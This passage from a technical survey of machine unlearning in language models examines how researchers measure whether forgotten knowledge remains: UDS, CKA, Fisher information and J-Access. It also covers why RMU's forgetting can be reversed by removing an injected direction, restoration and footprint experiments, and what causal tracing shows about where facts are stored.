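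The two groups also include no partial deletions, so a measure that tracks only one of two deleted records can pass the comparison as evidence about both. Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, consider a score meant to show that a model has lost two specific records out of 16. In their idealised case, the score's false response can be as low as 14% of its true response if the researchers compare it only with deletions of two other records. The lowest achievable figure is 43% when the comparisons also include models that lost just one of the two target records.

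UDS has been checked this way. In models trained without 10% of the forget set, average UDS was 0.153 at one billion parameters and 0.101 at eight billion. Together with the score of about 0.5 for models trained without half of the forget set, this suggests that the average rises roughly in proportion to the share left out.

### CKA and Fisher information

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares how two models arrange the same texts. It is close to 1 at a given layer if texts with similar hidden states in one model also have similar hidden states in the other. Lee, Kim and Jo turn it into a measure of erasure by asking how far unlearning has moved a model from the original towards the retain-only model:

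$$\text{erasure}_l = \text{clip}\left(\frac{C_l(\text{unlearned, retain-only}) - C_l(\text{original, retain-only})}{1 - C_l(\text{original, retain-only})},\,0,\,1\right)$$

Here $C_l$ is the similarity at layer $l$. The paper attributes the poor AUC to unlearning, which can change how representations are arranged without removing knowledge. That is a good reason to distrust CKA on unlearned models, but it cannot explain a poor result on models that never went through unlearning.

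A more likely cause is that knowledge of 20 invented authors hardly affects how a model arranges texts, which also depends on the learning rate, the number of passes and the format of the training text. The formula magnifies this problem. If the similarity between the original and retain-only models is 0.98, a change of 0.01 for any reason moves the erasure score by half its range.

Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of a text responds to a small change in each weight:

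$$F_i = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right]$$

This sensitivity tends to fall once a model has fitted a text, so it can partly indicate what the model has learned. But it also depends on the course of training, and Lee, Kim and Jo attribute its AUC of 0.712 to this. In each layer, they used the 0.1% of weights whose sensitivity in the retain-only model exceeded its value in the original model by the most. Using 0.01% or 1% made almost no difference.

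In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) instead use both measures to compare an unlearned model with the original. After one round of gradient ascent on Yi-6B, CKA stayed near 1 and retraining restored most of the lost accuracy. They conclude that the information was suppressed. The recovery is some evidence for this, although they retrained on the forget set itself. The CKA value adds little, because a retain-only model's CKA with the original would probably also be near 1.

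### Stability after rounding and relearning

The stability columns in the table come from 150 models unlearned with eight methods. Since rounding cannot add facts, a measure that finds them only after someone rounds the weights to four bits must have missed them before. Relearning on the forget set does add facts, so there the standard is how much the measure changes when the retain-only model gets the same training. With $m$ and $m'$ for the values before and after, and $\Delta = m' - m$, Lee, Kim and Jo define

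$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m' - m|}{|m'| + |m|}, \qquad R = 1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}} - \Delta_{\text{retain-only}}|}{|\Delta_{\text{unlearned}}| + |\Delta_{\text{retain-only}}|}$$

and average $Q$ (rounding) and $R$ (relearning) over models. The truth ratio's 0.234 for relearning means that models it had classified as unlearned often responded to relearning very differently from the retain-only model. For ROUGE, the cause was that they regained the answers much faster, a sign that some of the knowledge had remained. CKA scored 0.013 because even brief training changes the arrangement of hidden states.

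These figures do not all describe the same models, because for each measure the team counted only models that kept at least 80% of their usefulness and that the measure classified as unlearned. The ranking also depends on the formula. Dorna and colleagues penalised only changes that looked like recovering knowledge, and the truth ratio shared third place among their 12 measures. With the symmetric formula, which also penalises unexplained drops, the truth ratio came 16th of 20.

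The ranking may not hold for other models either. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) similarly evaluated 13 measures on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that takes both images and text. BLEU and ROUGE-L, which both measure word overlap, ranked best overall, although measures of this kind ranked near the bottom on TOFU.

### Predicting recovery with J-Access

A measure of remaining knowledge should also say something about the future, since knowledge that is still in the weights ought to return more easily. Song and colleagues designed J-Access to test this. They give a model questions that point to a forgotten author without containing the answer, and look for words associated with that author in the middle and later layers. To decode a hidden state $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ they use the Jacobian lens:

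$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\phi(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell)$$

This is the logit lens with an extra matrix $J_\ell$, which describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters a later layer's hidden states, averaged over ordinary text. The matrix is therefore a linear approximation of what the layers in between do. An author counts as accessible if any token associated with that author is among the ten highest-scoring at any of the chosen layers and positions. In the main version, these tokens are parts of the author's name, so the score mostly reflects whether the model still connects the question with the author. A second version adds words from the answers.

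Let $A$ be the share of questions with an accessible author, counting only questions on which the unlearned model does not output any of the tokens. The final score places the model between the original and the retain-only model on those same questions:

$$\text{J-Access} = \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{retain-only}}}$$

If the author is accessible on 60% of the questions in the original model, 10% in the retain-only model and 45% in the unlearned one, J-Access is 35/50, or 0.7.

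The team scored 398 public models from OpenUnlearning, covering eight unlearning methods. Of these, 85% had more access than the retain-only model, and the median J-Access was 0.69. After correction for the number of tests, 73% were significantly above the retain-only level. This is stronger evidence than the 85%, because chance alone could put about half of perfectly unlearned models above that level. NPO was an exception, with a median of 0.00 and only 26% of its models significantly above the retain-only level.

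They then retrained a selection of these models on some of the forgotten authors and tested them on others. A fact counted as revived if the overlap between the model's answer and the reference rose from below half of the original model's level to at least half. They adjusted each model's revival rate by subtracting the rate for a retain-only model given the same training. The table shows rank correlations with J-Access before retraining.

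| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Revival, all retrained models | +0.35 |
| Revival, adjusted for forget quality and usefulness | +0.33 |
| Revival, within each unlearning method | +0.45 |
| Revival, within each method, with answer words included | +0.71 |
| Steps needed to recover | −0.70 |
| Revival, models with forget quality above 0.01 | +0.18 |

The within-method result shows that J-Access does more than identify the weaker methods. Including the answer words made the prediction much better, as expected if the words in the main version mostly concern names. The correlation is weakest among the models that pass the ordinary output test, where a prediction would be most useful. It is 0.18 for these models, which accounts for only about 3% of the variation in ranks. The correlation may be low because these models differ less from one another, but J-Access is still little help in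 choosing between two of them.

Other measures have predicted recovery. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) train one probe on the original model and one on the unlearned model to tell whether a text belongs to the forget set, and require the two probes to agree. They call the information the probes share "residual knowledge". It was at most 0.003 bits for retrained models, and it correlated with the success of fine-tuning attacks at 0.60 to 0.71, compared with 0.39 to 0.51 for a test based only on output probabilities.

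An internal measure can correctly predict the result of retraining without showing that specific knowledge was removed, however. Xu and colleagues measure how far a model's hidden states have drifted from the original's. After 100 rounds of gradient ascent at three learning rates, the average drift on the forget set was 9.6, 11.5 and 133. Retraining brought accuracy on that set to about 80% in the first two cases and 2% in the third. But the third model had also drifted by 121 on the retain set, and its accuracy there stayed at 2%. Its large drift therefore indicated lasting damage to the model as a whole.

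### What holds for a model may not hold for a fact

J-Access could not predict which facts would return. Even with answer words included, it ranked a fact that later returned above one that did not 50.4% of the time in a typical model when the team fixed the direction of the prediction in advance, and 55.5% of the time otherwise. The probability of the answer before retraining did slightly better, at 58.2%. Adding J-Access to the other predictors improved the result by only 0.0002.

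Song and colleagues suggest that unlearning blocks a route that all the facts share, so which facts come back depends mostly on the retraining. Noise is another possible explanation, because the measurement for a single fact uses very little data, while a model's score averages over many questions. A signal too weak to distinguish between individual facts can therefore still distinguish between models.

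Either way, a high J-Access score is evidence that a model is more likely to regain forgotten material than a similar model with a lower score. It does not show that the model has kept a particular fact, and a low score for one fact does not show that the fact is gone. This seriously limits its use for deletion requests, which usually concern one person.

Measuring single items is harder in principle too. Suppose a test derives $n$ linear scores, one per item, from a shared set of readings with $r$ independent dimensions. Each score should respond strongly when its own item is deleted, and at most a fraction $\rho$ as strongly when another item is. Luo and colleagues prove that

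$$r \ge \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho^2}$$

With 256 items and 30 dimensions, $\rho$ must be at least 0.17 for any choice of scores. The team also found this problem in image classifiers retrained with one example left out. In one comparison, 7.8% of these exact deletions were detectable only when the test used more dimensions of the hidden states than the classifier's last layer uses. J-Access is not a linear score of this kind, so the theorem does not explain its failure on single facts.

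### Training against the measure

If low J-Access goes with less recovery, training models to have low J-Access might reduce recovery. Song and colleagues tried this by adding a term to the unlearning loss that penalized what the Jacobian lens could read. They used three random seeds for each penalty weight.

| Penalty weight | J-Access | UDS | Usefulness | Share of facts revived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
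| 0 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.283 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.347 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.387 |

J-Access fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but revival after retraining rose from 0.283 to 0.387. Three seeds per setting are too few to be confident that the penalty increases revival, and the models also lost some usefulness. The result better supports the weaker claim that lowering the score did not protect the models against revival. In models not trained to lower the score, low scores did go with low revival. Among models unlearned with gradient difference, one group had a J-Access of 0.09 and revived 2.5% of the facts, while another had 0.62 and revived 80%.

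The reason for the change is that the value of a low score as evidence depends on how often models that still have the knowledge also get one:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{low score} \mid \text{knowledge removed})}{\Pr(\text{low score} \mid \text{knowledge kept})}$$

Suppose 80% of models without the knowledge score low, but only 10% of models with it do. A low score is then eight times as likely if the knowledge is gone as if it remains. Training against the score rewards any change that lowers it, including moving the information to directions the lens does not measure. If 80% of the models that keep the knowledge now score low too, then even though the score's formula hasn't changed, a low score is equally likely either way and is no longer evidence that the knowledge is gone.

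Song and colleagues take the flat UDS as a sign that the penalty did not produce deeper deletion. But UDS did not rise or fall with the increase in revival either. Their comparison models trained with IdkDPO had a UDS of 0.81, only slightly above the 0.76 of the most heavily penalised models, yet they revived just 2% of the facts. So UDS is an imperfect guide to recovery too. This experiment did not test what happens when training targets UDS itself.

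Lee, Kim and Jo propose including UDS in the score that researchers use to choose settings. When they did so, a different NPO setting scored best, and its UDS was 0.199 higher than that of the previous best. Choosing among 18 trained models leaves much less room for hiding knowledge than optimizing the measure over thousands of updates, but a measure that helped select a model is no longer an independent check on it.

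### Whether measures that agree are independent

Across unlearned models, J-Access and UDS have a rank correlation of −0.72, so models with more access tend to show less erasure. Because J-Access decodes words and UDS patches hidden states into the original model, their agreement makes it less likely that either result is an artifact of its method.

Both measures, however, use an original and a retain-only model to set the scale, and both rely on TOFU and on the OpenUnlearning framework, whose experiments use the one-billion-parameter Llama. Stronger unlearning could also push both scores in the same direction even if neither tracks knowledge. A more demanding test would take models with equally strong unlearning on which the two measures disagree, and check which one better predicts recovery.

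Internal measures have already given conflicting results for RMU. Goel and colleagues found less residual knowledge after RMU than after any of the other four methods they tested, in three families of models with seven to nine billion parameters. For J-Access, RMU's median was 0.88, well above the overall median of 0.69. The models and settings differed, and so did what was measured. Goel and colleagues' probes detect whether a text belongs to the forget set, which is not the same as whether the model knows the answer. RMU's results also vary greatly with its settings. Song and colleagues report a UDS of 0.17 for one group of RMU models and 0.99 for another.

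Goel and colleagues' experiments include larger models but still depend on TOFU. Its fine-tuned facts may be easier to remove than pretrained ones, as Deeb and Roger suspect. A threshold that works on TOFU, such as the UDS of 0.77 that best separates the two groups of 30, may therefore not work on pretrained knowledge. Testing this would require models that had never read the relevant text, and the filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could be used.

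## What unlearning changes inside a model

Researchers who apply unlearning to a model have both the original and the changed version, so they can compare the two and undo parts of the change to see which ones matter. This makes claims about how the model stopped giving an answer easier to test than claims about how it stored the answer.

The best-studied case is RMU, whose loss pushes the hidden states of forget-set text towards a large random vector at one layer. The leading account is that the early layers of the resulting model detect text on a forbidden topic and add a large vector to its hidden states, so the later layers, which RMU never changed, cannot compute a sensible answer.

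### A disruption that starts at one word

Łucki and colleagues traced this in Zephyr-7B with a multiple-choice question about virulence factors. They measured the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, between the hidden states of all the question's tokens at layer 7, the last layer that RMU changes. The hidden states of the first 22 tokens were only moderately similar. From token 23 ("vir", the start of "virulence") onward, nearly all the hidden states had a similarity above 0.8 with one another. Similarity did not jump like this in the original model.

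Vocabulary, rather than intent, seems to trigger the disruption. When asked how to protect oneself from bacteria, the RMU model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then misspelled "sanitizer" and soon produced only fragments. The team suspects a feedback loop in which each topical word in the model's own answer disrupts it further. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* compares such words to backdoor triggers, which attackers plant in a model during training. A single word from the forget set can disrupt the answer to an otherwise harmless question.

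The same paper argues that NPO and related methods also work by adding something like noise. If a small random shift $\mathbf{v}$ with variance $\mu$ in each dimension is added to a hidden state $\mathbf{z}$, the expected loss is about

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{v})] \approx \ell(\mathbf{z}) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\text{Tr}\!\left(\nabla^2 \ell(\mathbf{z})\right)$$

The last term is positive where the loss curves upwards, so noise raises the loss on forget-set text, as NPO does. But many other changes also raise the loss, so this similarity does not establish that noise and NPO share a mechanism. The approximation also fits RMU poorly, because RMU's vector is large and always points the same way.

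### Removing the injected vector

If the vector causes the forgetting, removing it should bring the answers back. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, estimated the vector's direction from the average difference between the two models' hidden states on hazardous prompts, then removed that direction from the RMU model's hidden states. The model became coherent again, though some of its fluent answers were wrong. It regained about 71% of the accuracy it had lost on the WMDP biology questions and 45% on cybersecurity. Arditi and Chughtai call the unlearning that this reversed shallow and the rest deep.

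The deep part of the unlearning may be smaller than these figures suggest. Łucki and colleagues removed a separate direction at each layer, which raised biology accuracy from 29.9% to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% for the original model. Removing a single direction raised it to only 54.2%. The layer-by-layer method also fully restored cybersecurity accuracy. It removed the same directions for every question, so it cannot have supplied the answers. Much of what looked like deep unlearning was therefore probably disruption that removing a single direction had not undone.

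*Fantastic Directions and Where to Find Them* (duahaulaplanh, 2026), a note based on an undergraduate thesis, reports that removing one direction in Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, recovered 74.2% of the lost accuracy on biology and 65.8% on cybersecurity. As a control, removing a random direction at right angles to the first recovered almost nothing.

The note also found that the directions for biology and cybersecurity had a similarity above 0.8 at many layers, and concluded that the topics share one mechanism. This similarity may partly come from the way RMU draws its random vectors. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, each entry is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Two independent vectors of this kind have a similarity of about

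$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[xy]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{1/4}{1/3} = 0.75$$

because all their entries are positive. If the thesis used this recipe with one vector per topic, the two directions would have been similar even without a shared mechanism.

There is less evidence about how the model detects the topic. In the Gemma model, features for infectious diseases and medical imaging contributed to the injected direction after RMU, while the corresponding features before RMU were generic. This suggests that RMU reuses the model's existing ability to recognise the topic. RMU's code changes only the output weights of the MLP, which are the value vectors, and not the keys. Arditi and Chughtai therefore propose that RMU may have shifted value vectors that were already active on hazardous text towards the random vector, but their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

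### Changing the direction changes the side effects

*Beyond Forgetting* replaced the random target vector with directions that stand for a concept. Each direction came from a probe trained to separate, for example, true answers from false ones. In Zephyr-7B, WMDP accuracy fell from 54.4% to 28.2% with the truth direction and to 25.6% with a random one, so the choice of direction made little difference to forgetting. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 55.0% to 62.3% with the truth direction, compared with 55.9% with the random one. The share of negative sentences the model labelled correctly fell from 82.5% to 43.9% with a direction for positive sentiment, and to 77.1% with the random one.

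The similar amounts of forgetting support the idea that the vector works by disruption. The side effects are harder to reconcile with a detector that responds only to hazardous topics, because the truthfulness questions and sentiment sentences were not about biology or cybersecurity. Either the detector also responds weakly to other text, or the update slightly shifts hidden states for all text. Comparing how far the hidden states of these texts and of hazardous text move along the chosen direction would help decide between the two explanations.

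Other results could still refute the account. The vector would not be a sufficient explanation if the original model still answered correctly after researchers added the vector to its hidden states. Arditi and Chughtai's more specific proposal would be wrong if the vector still appeared after researchers restored the original output weights of the neurons that respond to words like "virulence".

The account may not extend to other methods. Łucki and colleagues found that, for NPO, removing a direction at each layer recovered only about 45% of the lost biology accuracy and lowered general accuracy by more than 6 points. A forum post, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, found a clean direction that controls refusal in only one of six models unlearned on WMDP biology.

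### Putting back parts of the original model

Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, studied methods that train on the model's outputs. They applied gradient difference and DPO, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another, to Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B, training each model to unlearn ten familiar concepts, such as Harry Potter or the Olympic Games. They then restored the original model's MLP coefficients, value vectors or attention outputs, one type at a time, in five consecutive layers.

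They measured the effect with a knowledge recovery score:

$$\text{KRS} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}(L_{\text{restored}},\, L_{\text{original}})}{\text{MSE}(L_{\text{unlearned}},\, L_{\text{original}})}$$

$L$ stands for a model's scores for possible next tokens, and MSE is the mean squared difference, averaged over 30 generated tokens and ten questions per concept. A score of 1 means the original next-token scores have fully returned, and 0 means restoration made no difference. Restoring an ingredient in one layer can also change the other ingredients in later layers, so a second version held the others at their unlearned values. The table shows the approximate highest scores.

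| What the team restored | Other ingredients free to change | Other ingredients held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value vectors | below 0.001 | very small |
| Attention outputs | above 0.3 | 0.08 (Llama), 0.2 (OLMo) |
| Coefficients | 0.8 or more | 0.8 or more |
| Coefficients and attention outputs | above 0.9 | not tested |

The team concludes that unlearning changes how the model retrieves knowledge and leaves the knowledge in the value vectors. The low score for value vectors does not establish this by itself. If $\mathbf{m}$ and $W_V$ are the original coefficients and value vectors, and $\mathbf{m}'$ and $W_V'$ the unlearned ones, the change in a layer's output is

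$$\mathbf{m}'W_V' - \mathbf{m}W_V = (\mathbf{m}' - \mathbf{m})\,W_V + \mathbf{m}'\,(W_V' - W_V)$$

Restoring the value vectors removes only the last term, which is small whenever the relevant coefficients are small, however much the value vectors have changed. Suppose network A in the Bergen example had also lost the content of its value vector. The vector's contribution would be 0 × 0, and restoring its content would make it 0 × 2, which is still 0.

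The coefficient result is better evidence. Restoring the original coefficients recovered most of the original scores while the unlearned value vectors stayed in place, so those vectors still worked. But the coefficients were restored in the last two or three layers, and the facts may be stored earlier. The coefficients also came from a run of the original model, which could produce the answer, so they may have contained information about the answer. Copying hidden states close to the output has the same problem.

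The result also doesn't mean that the update acted in the last layers, because a coefficient depends on both its key and the incoming hidden state, which changes in much earlier layers can alter. RMU changes no weights in the last layers, but if it disrupts the hidden states that reach them, the coefficients there must change too.

### Value vectors that decode to a concept

Comparing the value vectors before and after unlearning avoids the problem of small coefficients. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces the ConceptVectors benchmark for this purpose. Applying the logit lens's projection to a value vector gives a score for every token. If the highest-scoring tokens were "Hogwarts", "Dumbledore" and "wizard", the vector would seem to encode Harry Potter. The benchmark contains hundreds of such concept vectors from two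 open models.

Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors. Ablating the vectors directly removed the associated knowledge and made the model less vulnerable to prompts designed to extract it.

The first finding is good evidence that the updates mostly acted elsewhere. Concluding that the knowledge remained also requires assuming that a vector that decodes to a concept stores knowledge about it. But decoding reveals only which words the vector makes more likely when it is active. A vector that promotes "Hogwarts" and "Dumbledore" could help with any text about Harry Potter without encoding who his best friends are. Ablation shows that the model needs the vector to give its answers, but this would also be true if the vector only helped turn facts stored elsewhere into words.

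*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) found that suppressing a single French-specific feature in Gemma 3 stopped the model from producing French but left its comprehension of French intact. A test that looked only at what the model wrote would have missed the intact comprehension. The result does not refute the premise of ConceptVectors, because it concerns a language rather than a fact, and features of hidden states rather than value vectors. Researchers could test that premise in a similar way, by ablating a concept vector and then checking whether the model still recognises correct answers or uses the facts in reasoning.

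Even if the premise holds, a whole value vector may be too coarse a unit to edit, because it may contribute to several concepts. In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) instead edit individual features within the parameters, and report that this removes conceptual knowledge more precisely and reliably.

### The footprint of an update

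Ataee and Triantafillou compare the original and unlearned models without singling out any vectors. Their TRIAGE framework uses Fisher information. Let $F(C; \theta)$ be the list of every weight's sensitivity for a collection of texts $C$ in the original model, and $F(C; \theta')$ the same list after unlearning. The footprint is

$$\Delta(C) = \frac{\lVert F(C; \theta) - F(C; \theta') \rVert}{\lVert F(C; \theta) \rVert} \times 100\%$$

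They calculate it for forget-set text, for adjacent text from the same field that the model should still know, and for general text from Wikipedia. They then assign each unlearned model to the first of these classes that fits:

- **No-op:** all three footprints are below 1.5%.
- **Globally destructive:** the footprint on general text is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of the other two.
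- **Partially localised:** the footprint is larger on forget-set text than on adjacent text.
- **Collateral dominant:** the footprint on adjacent text is at least as large as on forget-set text.

The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on WMDP, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column gives the drop in WMDP accuracy as a percentage of the original accuracy.

| Method | Class | Forget-set text | Adjacent text | General text | Accuracy lost |
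|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU | No-op | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.03 ± 0.00 | 0.21 ± 0.17 | 0.1% |
| RMU | Partially localised | 7.05 ± 0.32 | 6.04 ± 1.19 | 0.24 ± 0.17 | 48.4% |
| Adaptive RMU | Collateral dominant | 6.43 ± 0.18 | 6.62 ± 1.11 | 0.50 ± 1.06 | 53.9% |
| NPO | Collateral dominant | 6.06 ± 1.49 | 12.24 ± 5.11 | 1.85 ± 4.57 | 29.4% |
| DPO | Collateral dominant | 7.60 ± 1.88 | 17.82 ± 2.09 | 0.22 ± 0.20 | 9.3% |
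| Gradient ascent | Globally destructive | 4.17 ± 2.65 | 6.86 ± 4.84 | 15.26 ± 16.1 | 55.1% |

Adaptive RMU and gradient ascent reduced WMDP accuracy by almost the same share, but Adaptive RMU's footprint on general text was 0.5% and gradient ascent's was 15.3%. The gradient ascent figure is very uncertain, though the collapse of that model's general accuracy also suggests a large footprint. The difference between RMU and Adaptive RMU is less convincing. They fall into different classes, but for each method the intervals for forget-set and adjacent text overlap.

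The class also depends on the model and the material. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. NPO was partially localised on MUSE-Books, a benchmark of memorised book passages. Its footprint there was 13.29% on forget-set text and 0.03% on adjacent text.

"Localised" here refers to kinds of text, not parts of the network, because the formula combines the sensitivities of all the weights into one number. Even the full list of sensitivities would not show where knowledge is stored, because a weight's sensitivity depends on how the rest of the network processes the text and can change even if the update never touched that weight. In the Bergen example, networks A, B and C could all have a footprint on text about Mirela Dostan, although only C has lost the fact. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that their checks do not validate any inferred location, since nobody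 knows where these models actually store knowledge.

The footprint is not a reliable measure of damage either. DPO had a footprint of 17.8% on adjacent text, but accuracy on adjacent questions fell by only 6.6%. Across the 12 methods, the difference between the forget-set and adjacent footprints was essentially uncorrelated with the corresponding difference in lost accuracy ($r = -0.13$). The footprint may reflect damage that the questions do not detect, or changes that do not matter.

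### Why some facts are harder to unlearn

The same update can erase one answer and leave another. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, looked for an explanation in the original model's circuits. A circuit is the set of connections between components that matters most for an answer. To estimate the importance of a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, they start from the approximation

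$$\text{importance} \approx \Delta a_u \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_v}$$

where $\Delta a_u$ is the change in $u$'s activation when researchers replace it, and the derivative is the sensitivity of the output measure $M$ to $v$'s activation.

The team first ran unlearning repeatedly to find TOFU questions that were consistently easy or hard to forget, and extracted a reference circuit for each group. They then scored every question by comparing its circuit with the two references:

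$$\text{CUD} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

Here $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the circuit's similarities to the easy and hard references. A score near 0 predicts that a question will be easy to unlearn, and a score near 1 that it will be hard.

The predictions were correct on average across four unlearning methods. Unlearning efficacy, which is 100 minus the model's remaining score on the forget set, was 57.8 for the standard forget set, 61.1 for questions with low CUD scores and 43.7 for those with high scores. The circuits for the easier, low-score questions relied more on connections near the input and between early and middle MLP layers. Those for the harder, high-score questions used more connections between deeper layers and more that led directly to the output. The team suggests that unlearning can disrupt a compact, frequently reused circuit more easily than one spread over many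 connections.

This is a correlation, and the circuits may not be the cause. Question length does not explain it, since length had almost no correlation with CUD (−0.02). But some authors' names appear very often in the hard group. "Kalkidan Abera" appears 20 times, and TOFU has only 20 questions per author, so perhaps certain authors are hard to forget for some other reason. Another difficulty score is based on how much small changes to the weights affect an answer's probability. CUD had a weak negative correlation with that score (−0.27), so the two cannot both be good general measures of difficulty.

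The circuits also come from the model before unlearning, so they do not show how unlearning changed them. Successful unlearning might disrupt an easy circuit, or it might leave the circuit intact and block its output in later layers. The second possibility is plausible because the effect of unlearning was most visible in the last layers in the restoration experiments by Hong, Zou and colleagues, while the easy circuits lie mostly in the early and middle layers. Extracting the circuits again after unlearning would help distinguish the two possibilities.

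## What it takes to locate knowledge in a component

The claim that the original model kept some knowledge in component C can mean several things:

- C is necessary if the model loses the knowledge without it.
- C is sufficient if it can supply the knowledge to a model that lacks it.
- C is specific if changing it leaves other knowledge intact.
- C is unique if no other component would do in its place.

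Most experiments test only one or two of these claims, and good evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

### Two routes to the same fact

Suppose that a network has learned Mirela Dostan's birthplace twice. An early lookup layer P adds 6 points towards "Bergen" when the network reads her name, and a late lookup layer Q adds another 6 just before the answer. A reader R passes everyone's birthplace points on to the output, and S handles punctuation. With a lower-case letter for what each component contributes, the score for "Bergen" is

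$$r(p + q) + s = 1 \times (6 + 6) + 0 = 12$$

"Lisbon" still gets 4 points from the sound of the name. The table shows what several tests would find. The retain-only model in the third column has its own reader but nothing like P or Q.

| Component | Answer after deleting it | Answer after copying it into the retain-only model | Does deleting it spare other birthplaces? | Could retraining it alone change the answer to "Lisbon"? |
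|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (early lookup) | Bergen | Bergen | Yes | Yes |
| Q (late lookup) | Bergen | Bergen | Yes | Yes |
| R (reader) | Lisbon | Lisbon | No | Yes |
| S (punctuation) | Bergen | Lisbon | Yes | Yes |

P is sufficient and specific but not necessary, because Q still supplies 6 points when P is deleted. P is also not unique, because Q has the same function. R is necessary but stores no birthplaces. Only P and Q together are necessary, sufficient and specific. A researcher who deleted P and checked only the model's answer would wrongly conclude that P did not hold the fact, even though that answer's lead over "Lisbon" would have fallen from 8 points to 2.

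The last column matters most here because unlearning usually retrains a component instead of deleting it. Even S could learn to subtract 12 points whenever the name appears. So a successful update shows that the component can block the answer, which is true of all four.

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, found something like P and Q in real language models. They fine-tuned four models on invented facts about which actors appeared together in which films. Then they ran each pretrained model with some of the fine-tuned weights swapped in, but only while it processed certain tokens:

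$$\tilde\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pretrained}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{fine-tuned}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is a weight matrix, $t$ is a token position, and the researchers choose $\gamma$. In some cases, using the fine-tuned weights on the first actor's name was enough, and in others, using them on the last token before the answer was enough. Using them at both positions restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere except at those two positions restored almost none, so the two pathways were jointly necessary. Without the late pathway, accuracy fell to nearly zero in three models but was much higher in GPT-2 XL, so whether that pathway was necessary by itself depended on the model.

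To tell lookup layers from readers, the team also trained another model on sentences of the same form that did not contain the tested facts. The late pathway relied on attention that had learned the form of the task and on feed-forward layers near the output that had learned the particular facts.

### What causal tracing measures

Causal tracing, the method that restores saved hidden states to a run with a noised subject, is the most common way to look for the location of a fact. Let $s$ be the subject ("The Space Needle"), $r$ the rest of the prompt and $o$ the correct answer. With $\tilde s$ for the noised subject and $v_{t,\ell}$ for the saved state at token $t$ and layer $\ell$, the tracing effect is

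$$\text{TE}_{t,\ell} = p(o \mid \tilde s, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid \tilde s, r)$$

Dividing this by $p(o \mid s, r) - p(o \mid \tilde s, r)$ gives the fraction of the lost probability that restoring the state recovers. In one example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring a state raised it to 0.5, the fraction would be 0.499/0.922, or 54%. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers at once.

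This tests the sufficiency of hidden states, not weights. A state with a large effect carries information that later layers can use to produce the answer. In the invented network, restoring the output of P, Q or R would bring back "Bergen", so tracing would flag all three, including the reader that stores no birthplaces. Nief and colleagues point out that patching a state also overwrites everything earlier layers had put into it. The test therefore cannot distinguish a component that retrieved the information from one that only passed it along.

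### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Early work on model editing, which replaces one stored fact with another, used tracing to decide where to edit. The editing method ROME changes the output matrix of a single feed-forward layer. In GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, the default is layer 6, chosen from tracing effects averaged over many facts. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, edits to a layer should work best on the facts that tracing places in that layer.

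Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this prediction on 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. One was that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain, which an edit might change to Sweden. They edited each fact at nine different layers and measured how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability each edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o_{\text{false}} \mid s, r) - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}} \mid s, r)}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o_{\text{false}} \mid s, r)}$$

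At layer 6, the correlation between a fact's tracing effect and its rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts with larger tracing effects there. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. Across all layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores and the tracing effect explained 1.6%. Together they explained only 94.8%.

These percentages are less decisive than they look, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. Most of the variance was presumably the gap between the last layer and the others, which left little for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they scored performance on paraphrased prompts and the edits' side effects. They also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasure, where the update lowers the probability of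 the true answer, as unlearning does. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

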